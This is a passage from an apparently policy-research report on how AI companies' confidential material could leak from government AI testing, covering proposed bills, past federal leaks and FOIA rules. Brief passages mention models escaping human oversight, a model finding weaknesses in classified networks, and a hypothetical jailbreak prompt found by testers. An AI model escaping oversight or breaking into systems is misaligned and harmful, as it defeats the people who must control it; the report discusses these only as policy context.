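Suppose a very large developer discovers a cheap training method that makes its models much better at hacking. The IVO needs to know, because the discovery makes the company's published risk forecast wrong. The secret could then spread as follows, counting only copies outside the company:

1. An examiner reads the internal memo on the company's premises and takes notes. The IVO keeps them for at least five years (copy 1).
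2. The IVO hires a cybersecurity specialist to check the memo's claims, and the specialist keeps a file (copy 2).
3. The IVO describes the method in its report, which it must produce at least every six months. It keeps the report (copy 3) and sends it to the Under Secretary (copy 4).
4. The Justice Department requests the full report and the supporting materials (copy 5).
5. Every state attorney general who has opted in receives the report. If section 5(k) means the full version, this adds one copy per state.
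6. The company publishes a redacted version within 30 days. It contains no copy of the secret, but the company has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, so competitors may learn that there is a training method worth looking for.
7. If the IVO concludes that the method creates an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours (copy 6). If the Secretary then issues an emergency order, four congressional committees receive it within three days (copies 7 to 10). The order has to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity".

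The chain depends heavily on how the IVO writes its report. The bill requires a detailed assessment of the company's safeguards, but an assessor could write that "a new training method" had overtaken the forecast without explaining how the method works. Steps 3 to 5 would then spread much less information, though federal officials could still request the examiner's notes as supporting material.

### Anthropic's draft

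In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratory could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. Laboratories would also report critical safety incidents to the department.

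Commerce could not block a model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). This could create a new way for secrets to leak, because the government would have to file detailed evidence about how the model works and why its safeguards fail in order to win. Judges can seal such filings, but the lawyers, experts and court staff on the case would still have to read them.

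Coverage of the draft has focused on the power to block models and does not describe how evaluators would have to protect what they see. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on the companies' own security, but he also reports that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator that cuts costs may well spend less on guarding its clients' files too, and it would have no licence to lose after a leak. But a company worried about its secrets would have a reason to pay for a more careful evaluator.

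### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, wants AI companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the plan on October 26. ARI had already called for such disclosures in August, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Under that August proposal, companies would undergo government examinations, choose accredited private verifiers, and accept further audits assigned by the government.

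Companies would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. The reports would focus on metrics that an auditor can check and would describe how humans oversee the automated work. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that companies would report any material change within four business days. It argues that without these filings, only the laboratories would know whether the government's standards had fallen behind.

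This is much the same kind of information that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment in the autumn. A quarterly filing would be short, with little technical detail about any one model. It could still be among the most valuable documents on file, because a series of filings would show which company was pulling ahead and roughly when. The proposal makes the filings confidential, but a company would also want to know who could read them.

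The verifiers would contribute what they learn to the next round of federal standards. That would help regulators keep up, but it would also pose some risk to a company with an unusually good safeguard, since a standard based on that safeguard could show every competitor what to build.

### Is access this deep necessary?

Supporters argue mainly from distrust of the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what the models can do. They cited incidents in which models had escaped human oversight, argued that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Blumenthal made a similar case for S. 2938 in a press release quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department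 would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, accusing companies of rushing unsafe products to market. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also welcomed that bill.

These are good reasons for compulsory testing, but weaker ones for giving the Energy Department its own copy of the weights and training data. In the press release statements that FedScoop quotes, neither senator explains what officials would do with that copy. The best defense of the bill's long list is probably that nobody can predict what a tester will need in three years, and that a company could use a narrow list to refuse an awkward request. Congress could address those concerns by guaranteeing access to the material without requiring the company to deliver it.

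The companies accept outside testing in principle. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites resources that only the government has, such as classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This supports a federal role, since testers who know how real weapons programs work can ask a model better questions, but they can do that without having a copy of the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for independent evaluators to have "sufficient access" to frontier models and warns that weights are valuable targets for attackers, including states. The word "sufficient" leaves the amount of access open, which benefits Anthropic because the company would be negotiating it.

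Reviewers have also judged the bills mostly on grounds other than secrecy. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised FRONTIER's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, among other things, that the July bill overrode state laws and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The override would have helped companies keep secrets, because Section 9 barred states from requiring developers to give auditors access to weights, training data or source code.

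### Where the proposals stand

S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on introduction. FRONTIER went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Senate leaders from both parties worked on a separate bill and at one point considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by late September.

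The newest proposals would increase the government's access again. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that were on the table on December 4:

- **Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act** still relies on IVOs but no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.
- **The MONITOR Act**, by Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also uses IVOs and would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company could hardly refuse an assessor's request while it waited for that approval.
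- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the company's own staff could use them. The files could stay where they are, but the evaluators would learn more than any federal official does now, and would one day leave for other jobs.

Anthropic's draft has no announced sponsor. After safety advocates attacked it, the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised a revision, according to Hashim. The table compares the four plans with the fullest public record.

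| Proposal | What companies would disclose | Who would receive it | Protection for secrets | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Code, training data, weights, training and architecture details, on request | Energy Department; outside assessors where feasible | Classified testing; otherwise only general laws | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025; not enacted |
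| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Unredacted records and access to staff and systems; incident and risk reports | Auditors, IVOs and subcontractors; Commerce and Justice; states that opt in; Congress after an emergency order | Company security protocols; partial need-to-know limit; partial FOIA exemption; no penalty for officials who leak | Referred to two House committees in July 2026; Trahan has a revised version |
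| Anthropic's draft | Models and practices for evaluation; imminent risks; critical incidents | Registered evaluators; Commerce; a federal court if Commerce seeks to block a model | Not described in press accounts | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |
| ARI's blueprint | Material for examinations and audits; quarterly reports on automated research | Federal examiners; accredited verifiers | Confidential filing of the quarterly reports | A policy proposal, not a bill |

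## How has confidential information escaped from federal agencies and contractors?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a company's trade secrets leaking from an AI test by CAISI, the NSA, the Energy Department or their contractors, though two disclosures come close.

At a Senate hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Later that month, Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* gave a more cautious account from an anonymous official, who said Mythos had found weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The result was sensitive, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Still, it was mostly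 the government's secret, because it concerned holes in classified networks, and Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was good at hacking.

In the other disclosure, VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. News that a developer is close to some capability can be valuable to its rivals. But VandeHei does not name his sources, and he had spent the week in both Washington and San Francisco, so they could as easily work for the companies as for the government. Anthropic and OpenAI had announced some of their findings the day before. If anything, the episode reflects well on the agencies, because the information stayed secret for months.

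The lack of a known leak is weak evidence that the tests are safe. CAISI signed its first testing agreements only in 2024, and the government says little about the work. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies take part in the voluntary program, as DiMolfetta reported in August. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents about the testing framework, despite an agreement with the non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An agency that lost a company's secret would have reasons not to disclose the loss, and the company might too. Evidence about how such leaks happen must therefore come from other government work.

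### The contractor who took a job in order to leak

Charles Littlejohn stole tax records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) while working for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He had worked on IRS contracts there before, and he wanted to return because he thought President Trump was wrong not to have released his tax returns. He applied to two firms that might put him on a suitable project, according to court records described in Zetter Zero Day's *Booz Allen Tech Contractor Took IRS Job*. Booz Allen rehired him in September 2017, and by February 2018 he had access to taxpayer data.

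Littlejohn waited nine months before taking anything. Searching for the president's name might have set off an alert, so he used broader search terms that also returned other people's records. The IRS had controls to catch large downloads and uploads, but he got around them by sending the files to a private website he had set up. He then saved them to personal devices, including an iPod. By November 2018 he had 15 years of the president's records, and he gave them to the *New York Times* in 2019.

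His second theft was much larger. While helping the *Times* with its analysis, he noticed that some IRS databases cut off very long numbers. To understand the problem, he searched for taxpayers with huge gains and losses, and seeing rich people's tax bills persuaded him to leak those too. In June 2020 he wrote a query for the 500 highest incomes in each of the past 15 years. He mailed the results to the news organization ProPublica on a password-protected USB drive and later supplied the password. ProPublica published nearly 50 articles from the data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024.

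Most of Littlejohn's victims were businesses, although he was after a politician and some billionaires. The IRS eventually counted 405,427 affected taxpayers and told Congress that about 89% of them, or roughly 360,000, were business entities, according to Fox Business' *Former IRS contractor who leaked Trump tax returns also spilled info*. Many were presumably companies and partnerships belonging to the people he was interested in.

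TIGTA's *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, shows that counting the taxpayers affected by the theft took years. Investigators gave the IRS lists of 8,418 individuals and 70,343 businesses between January and May 2024. By November the IRS had raised the total to about 406,000. About 12,200 of its warning letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not know the number at first because the letters were mixed with other returned mail at a site in Philadelphia. An AI company that had not received such a warning would not know to change a leaked safeguard or ask a court to stop a competitor.

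It is also unclear who should have been monitoring Littlejohn. In January 2026 the Treasury cancelled its 31 contracts with Booz Allen, worth $21 million in total, and blamed the firm for inadequate safeguards, according to the department's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*. Booz Allen replied that the crime had taken place on government systems, which it could not monitor. Both statements can be true, because the firm chose and supervised Littlejohn while the IRS ran the computers. Neither noticed him taking 15 years of a president's tax records.

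An AI testing program could easily attract someone with similar motives. A tester who believes a company is hiding a dangerous result may feel obliged to publish it, and may take much more confidential information than the result itself.

### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used confidential information he saw at work to trade shares, rather than leaking it to the press or a rival company. He could log in to the FDA's internal database of drug applications, which showed how each review was going. He bought a company's shares when an approval was coming and bet against them when he expected bad news, using accounts in other people's names.

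The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced his trading to at least 27 announcements about 19 companies between 2006 and 2011. He made or saved about $3.8 million. Investigators put monitoring software on his work computer and watched him look up a drug before he traded. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and also received a five-year sentence.

Liang needed to know only whether the agency would grant approval, not a formula or a manufacturing process, and he could remember that without taking any documents. AI testing now produces similar information. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. Google, Microsoft and the companies that sell them chips are publicly traded, so an official who knew that a major model would be late could profit without copying any files. Access logs would not help much if the official's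 job included looking at the decision.

### Break-ins at the SEC and CISA

In 2016, hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC system through which public companies file their reports. They exploited a flaw in the part that handles test filings, which companies submitted to check that a document would go through. Some of these test filings contained real, unpublished earnings.

In one case described by prosecutors, hackers stole a company's test filing six minutes after the company uploaded it at 3:32 p.m. A trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before the market closed. The company announced its results at 4:02, and the trader sold the shares within about a day for a profit of more than $270,000. According to the SEC's complaint, the ring traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million in profits.

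The SEC noticed the intrusion and fixed the flaw in 2016, but it didn't learn until August 2017 that somebody might have traded on the stolen information. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, told the public that September. Clayton is now Director of National Intelligence and leads the White House's AI task force.

In January 2024 an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a website run by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Chemical plants had used it to tell the government which dangerous substances they held, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect themselves. The intruder got in through a remote-access product made by Ivanti and installed a program for issuing commands to the machine. CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti products days earlier.

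CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data, and said the data was encrypted. But in June it warned companies that someone might have seen their vulnerability assessments and security plans. The legal authority for the chemical security program had expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in, but the agency still held the plants' files. If CISA had deleted them when the program lapsed, the intruder would have found much less. The June executive order on AI testing likewise sets no deadline for deleting a company's material.

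A chemical plant's security plans are fairly similar to the safeguard documents that AI companies give to testers, because an attacker could use either to find weak points.

### Thefts from the NSA and the CIA

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency. In April 2017 it released one called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix the month before, but many organizations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England.

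The government has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Around the time of the first release, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who worked for Booz Allen, and found that he had been taking classified material home for about two decades. Prosecutors estimated the digital material at up to 50 terabytes. They never charged him with passing anything to the Shadow Brokers.

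The cause of the CIA's loss is clearer. Joshua Schulte, a software developer who had fallen out with his colleagues and managers, copied the agency's hacking tools in the spring of 2016. WikiLeaks published the collection a year later as "Vault 7". An internal CIA task force estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because the network did not keep the records needed to determine the amount. The task force also found that users shared administrator passwords, that the agency had no effective controls on removable storage, and that old data stayed available to everybody indefinitely. The unit had focused on building tools and neglected the security of the network it built them on.

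These cases matter because the NSA is now a leading tester of AI models. VandeHei thinks it is the only agency with the skills and staff to attack the top models properly. He may be right, and its classified networks are surely harder to break into from outside than an office system at the Commerce Department. But in the two cases with a known culprit, the man already had a clearance and worked inside. Tens of thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors work at the NSA's headquarters complex.

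The amounts taken also make it somewhat less reassuring that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. Martin took home several times that much over about twenty years, and Schulte may have done the same in far less time.

The Energy Department's laboratories have both very secure networks and much more ordinary ones. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that AI training systems, data staging areas and cloud tools often run outside the closed networks that hold nuclear weapons work. A company told that its model will go to a weapons laboratory should ask which building and network will hold it.

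### A published key and a chatbot upload

The evidence on recent carelessness is thinner because it comes mostly from reporters. In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a staff member of DOGE, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had published a script containing a private xAI key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to about fifty of xAI's models and still worked after the staff member took the script down. Anyone who found it could query the models but could not download their weights. Krebs did not establish that the key was connected to the man's government work. The incident shows how a federal employee can expose a company's models with one careless upload, but it was not a leak from a government test.

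In January 2026, Politico reported that CISA's acting director had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only," and the uploads set off automated warnings at CISA. The agency said he had permission to use ChatGPT and used it only briefly. Politico relied on unnamed officials, and neither the documents nor the results of an internal review are public.

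Even on the agency's version, this seems the most likely way for a secret to leave an AI testing office. A busy official with a 90-page risk analysis will want a summary. If the analysis is from Anthropic and the official pastes it into an ordinary ChatGPT account, a copy goes to the servers of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. An official could do this without being disloyal or even particularly foolish. OpenAI might never look at the copy, and government versions of these products usually come with stricter terms. Agencies have also published secrets by accident, as the FDA did when it posted a drug maker's secrets on its website.

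### What auditors have found

Audits can identify weaknesses whether or not anyone has exploited them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined seven FDA computer systems in 2016, four years after Liang went to prison for misusing one of the agency's databases. Some of the seven systems held drug companies' proprietary data. GAO found that the FDA had not always limited users' access to what their jobs required, encrypted sensitive data or monitored activity on its systems. It recommended 166 specific technical fixes in a restricted report.

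In 2023, GAO found that the Energy Department had still not carried out seven required measures for its insider-threat program, which it set up in 2014, despite nearly 50 findings and recommendations from independent reviewers. The program mainly protects nuclear secrets, which the department presumably guards more carefully than it would guard a company's training recipe. S. 2938, the bill that would send model weights to the department, adds no insider controls of its own.

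Not every allegation of improper disclosure is substantiated. In the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inspection Report*, inspectors investigated a claim that nuclear weapons laboratories were publishing research that export rules required them to withhold. They examined three papers from Los Alamos and one from Lawrence Livermore and did not substantiate the claim. Four papers are a small sample, however, and export-controlled research differs from a company's secrets.

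None of these audits covers an office that tests AI models. A review of how CAISI and the NSA store company material would be more informative than all the analogies in this section, but no such review appears to be public.

### Which AI secrets could leave by the same routes

The cases carry over unevenly, because a terabyte file, an idea and a report are such different things to steal.

| Route | Weights | Training methods | Written analyses |
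|---|---|---|---|
| Insider copies files (Littlejohn, Schulte) | Possible if the agency holds the file and has poor controls | Easy, if someone has written the method down | Easy |
| Insider profits from a fact (Liang) | Hardly applies | Possible, by selling an idea or taking it to a new job | Easy; a test result or release date may be enough |
| Outsider breaks in (EDGAR, CISA) | Possible if the file is on a connected system; the transfer takes time | Likely to be in the stolen documents | Easy; reports sit on office networks |
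| Carelessness (xAI key, ChatGPT) | Unlikely for the file; a leaked key lets strangers use the model | Likely, in notes or pasted text | The most likely of all |

Written analyses can leak by every route because they are small, many people need to read them, and officials email them, summarize them and attach them to other reports. Almost everything that leaked in the cases above was similar: tax records, draft earnings, security plans and the status of an application. The exception was the hacking tools, which are the best precedent for model weights because a thief could use them immediately without understanding how they worked.

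Whether model weights could leak from an agency depends mostly on whether it has a copy, since an insider like Schulte can't take a file the agency doesn't have.

Leaks of methods are harder to judge because the record contains no good example of someone carrying a technique out of an agency in their memory. Such leaks could go undetected, since a remembered technique leaves no evidence like Littlejohn's database queries or Liang's brokerage statements.

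### Why these cases give no leak rate

The chance that a given secret leaks from a given agency can't be calculated, because both the number of leaks and the total number of secrets the agency held are missing.

Most of the known leaks came to light because someone published the information or traded on it. Littlejohn gave his files to newspapers, the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks posted theirs online, and Liang and the EDGAR ring traded in markets that regulators monitor for odd patterns. A spy or a competitor would do none of this. The CIA's task force said that if the thief had given the agency's tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them, the agency might still not have known they were gone.

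No one publishes a count of the secrets that stayed secret. The FDA alone handles thousands of drug applications, and a list of leaks omits most of them because they have no known leak. The total is even less clear for AI tests. NIST counted more than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026, while the NSA publishes no figure. The amount of confidential material in each evaluation might also vary, from a few saved answers to a thick file on safeguards.

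Forty tests with no known leaks would still be weak evidence that the leak rate is low. If each test independently had a 7% chance of leaking something, the chance of completing all 40 without a leak would be about 5% (0.93 to the 40th power). A clean record is therefore just enough to make a 7% rate doubtful, and it is very little evidence against a rate of 2% or 3%. This also assumes that every leak is discovered. If only half are, the same record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the real rate could well be far lower.

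### Are the companies any safer?

On the public record, AI companies have lost more AI secrets than the government has. For example, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private online chat gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a training-data supplier, and was still using the model about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems.

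The group could use the model, but there is no sign that it copied the weights. The press had already learned that Mythos existed because Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, thought a leak was inevitable because Anthropic had shared the model with about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. His reasoning also applies to a government review spread over several agencies.

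Employees are the other main source of leaks. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit ventures in China. He had copied text from internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Littlejohn used a similar method at the IRS. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking, but the reporters could not establish what the two had leaked.

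In a more recent dispute, OpenAI said on October 1, 2026 that it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026) reported that the matter involved work with an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, and what they had permission to share, to tell whether this was a leak or ordinary cooperation that the company came to dislike. A government tester could be drawn into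 a similar dispute after receiving useful information from an engineer who was trying to help.

The companies hold all of their own secrets all the time, thousands of employees work with them every day, and reporters follow the companies closely, so their longer list of known leaks does not show that they are more careless. A testing agency sees only a selection of those secrets for a few weeks. For any single company, its own staff and suppliers are therefore probably a larger danger than the agency, at least while the agency does not hold the weights. Some officials seem to agree. VandeHei reports a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the encryption work, and he also notes that the laboratories are in charge of their own security.

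But a company faces its own leaks whether or not it agrees to a test, so the risk of a government leak adds to the risk it already has. An intruder in the right office at CAISI or the NSA might get test results and safeguard documents from most of the leading American developers at once, whereas one at Anthropic would get Anthropic's secrets. The nearest equivalent in the private sector is a shared supplier such as Mercor, where the theft that began the Mythos episode took place.

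## When may or must the government publish what it learned?

An agency can also disclose a company's information lawfully, and sometimes it must. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a competitor, can request federal records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. An official who sends a test report to a reporter after a proper FOIA review has acted lawfully, even if the company loses money as a result. Privately sending the reporter the same file with the company's secrets still in it would probably be a crime.

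Most FOIA exemptions are optional, so an agency may release material it could have withheld, but it has much less choice about business secrets. The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to disclose them without legal authorization, and FOIA does not authorize the release of material it exempts. In practice, the agency must withhold whatever Exemption 4 covers and release the rest.

No federal statute appears to require CAISI or the NSA to publish test results that no one has requested. Whether the public sees them depends on whether the agency chooses to publish them or someone files a request.

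### How a request works

Suppose a reporter wants CAISI's evaluation of a particular model.

1. The reporter describes the records in writing and need not give a reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond, plus another 10 in unusual circumstances. If the reporter asks for faster treatment, it must rule on that within 10 calendar days.
2. Officials search for records that the agency made or obtained and still controls. A memo that testers read on the company's own screen and never copied is probably out of reach. A copy that a contractor keeps on the agency's behalf is not.
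3. If the records contain business information, the agency tells the company and gives it time to object.
4. Officials go through the records line by line. They must release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so one secret paragraph does not justify withholding the whole report.
5. A reporter who is unhappy with the result can appeal within the agency and then sue. The judge decides the matter afresh, may read the records in private, and puts the burden of proof on the agency. The agency normally has to file a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

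The third step comes from Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987. Under the order, a company can mark documents as confidential when submitting them. If the agency overrules the company's objections, it must explain why in writing and say when it will release the records, so that the company has time to go to court. The order creates no enforceable right, but the Commerce Department, like most departments, has written a similar procedure into its own regulations, which bind it.

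Agencies often miss these deadlines. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports a record backlog and 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. A delay that long unintentionally protects companies, because the model may already be on sale by the time the agency answers.

The same article describes agencies experimenting with AI to process requests. It treats acknowledging a request or removing duplicate files as low-risk. Deciding what to redact is riskier, because if a tool missed one line of a training recipe, the agency would publish that line.

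### What counts as confidential

FOIA's Exemption 4, reprinted in a *Statutory Appendix* filed with the Supreme Court, covers only trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person" that is privileged or confidential. "Person" includes companies but not federal agencies, so an agency's own findings usually fall outside the exemption unless releasing them would reveal what a company supplied. A federal appeals court applied that exception in 2023 to records that a passengers' group had requested from the safety review of Boeing's 737 MAX. The court allowed the aviation regulator to withhold even its own comments where they would have revealed Boeing's confidential material.

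The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. Most courts then required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

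By saying "at least", the Court left open whether private information loses its protection if a company hands it over without any assurance. The Justice Department later advised agencies that an assurance can be implied, and that silence does not normally forfeit protection unless the agency had indicated that it would publish. That advice helps companies but does not bind judges, so an AI company takes an unnecessary risk if it emails a technical memo to a tester before anyone has signed an agreement.

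Since 2016, Congress has allowed an agency to withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits the release. The non-profit Protect Democracy relied on this rule in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) for the White House's AI testing framework. In a 2022 case about drug trial records, the federal appeals court in New York held that the interest behind Exemption 4 is the company's commercial or financial interest. That holding restores part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* had removed. An agency might have trouble explaining how a company would be hurt by revealing the design of a model that everybody stopped using two years ago. It can argue instead that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits the release, but courts have not settled how widely that argument applies.

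If an agency rejects a company's objection, the company can sue to stop the release. This is called a reverse-FOIA suit, and it goes back to *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the car maker tried to keep the government from releasing reports about its workforce. Chrysler argued that FOIA's exemptions forbade the release, but the Supreme Court held that they only permit an agency to withhold records. The Court also held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act. But the company can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the general law on federal agencies, on the ground that the release would break the Trade Secrets Act. The judge mostly looks at the record the agency had before it, so a company needs to put its evidence into the original objection. It also has to sue before the release date.

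### Classified records and other statutes

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. Judges defer heavily to the government on whether a disclosure would be dangerous. But Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. Officials therefore cannot classify a training method just because a competitor would want it.

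Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. Since 2009, a new statute counts only if it "specifically cites to this paragraph", meaning section 552(b)(3). Section 5(r) of the proposed FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, makes the reports of independent verification organizations (IVOs) "exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5" but does not cite the paragraph, so on a plain reading it does not meet this requirement.

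The drafters may have copied older wording. U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information*, a provision on export trade certificates, uses the same language, but Congress passed it in 1982, when no citation was required.

The mistake might be harmless. One Congress cannot bind the next, so a later statute that plainly exempts some records arguably does so whether or not it follows the 2009 rule. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about this in 2020, in cases about gun-tracing data. Congress had restricted the release of the data in a 2012 budget law that did not cite the paragraph. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the restriction did not qualify under Exemption 3, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that it did. Section 5(r) has a better chance of qualifying than the budget law because it at least mentions FOIA. But a requester in San Francisco could sue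 there and rely on the Ninth Circuit's reading. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "(b)(3)" after "552".

Even if section 5(r) did not protect an IVO's report, Exemption 4 would protect much of it. An IVO is a private body, so the government would obtain the whole report from a person, as Exemption 4 requires. That includes test results that would have been the agency's own if CAISI had run the tests. Moving tests from officials to private assessors would therefore make the results easier to withhold.

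### An invented report, line by line

Suppose CAISI has tested a model from Alder, an invented company, under an agreement that promises confidentiality. The model has been on sale for two months when a reporter requests the test report, which is unclassified.

| Line in the report | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model completed 14 of 20 simulated break-ins." | Release | CAISI produced the figure, and the model is public |
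| The exact prompt that got past Alder's safeguards | Withhold until Alder fixes the flaw, if a legal ground exists; release the fact that testers found one | Danger of misuse, though FOIA protects it poorly |
| "Each word passes through 8 of 256 subnetworks." | Withhold | Alder supplied this detail and keeps it private |
| Alder's forecast of its next model's hacking skill | Withhold, except for sentences that Alder has already published | Alder supplied it in confidence, and a rival could use it |

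Alder would probably cite the agreement to object to releasing the score, but an agency cannot avoid FOIA by promising secrecy in a contract. The promise helps show that the information Alder supplied is confidential, whereas CAISI got the score from its own experiment. Alder would have a better argument if the model were still unreleased, because the score would then reveal the abilities of a product that only Alder and the testers had seen. If the test were part of the classified benchmarking process under the June 2026 executive order, Exemption 1 would probably keep the score secret whether or not the model had been released.

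The jailbreak is the hardest line to decide because it is the most dangerous thing in the report and no exemption fits it well. CAISI's testers invented the prompt, so Alder did not supply it, and it has little commercial value. Agencies used to withhold such material under Exemption 2, which concerns personnel rules, on the theory that release would help people break the law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps showing where explosives were stored.

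CAISI could argue that the prompt reveals how Alder's safeguards work, which would bring it closer to the Boeing case. Otherwise, officials could classify the prompt. Executive Order 13526 allows them to do that even after a FOIA request arrives, provided the information concerns national security. They must do so document by document, with a senior official's involvement. A prompt that produces instructions for a nerve agent would probably qualify, but one that makes the model insult its users would not, so CAISI might have to release it.

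The architecture detail is clearly protected if Alder supplied it. If CAISI's testers had worked it out from the model's answers, the Boeing reasoning would probably still protect it.

Officials should compare the forecast with Alder's public safety report before blacking anything out. If Alder has already announced that it expects its next model to be better at hacking, that prediction is no longer confidential, though the numbers behind it may still be.

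### What Congress and courts can still get

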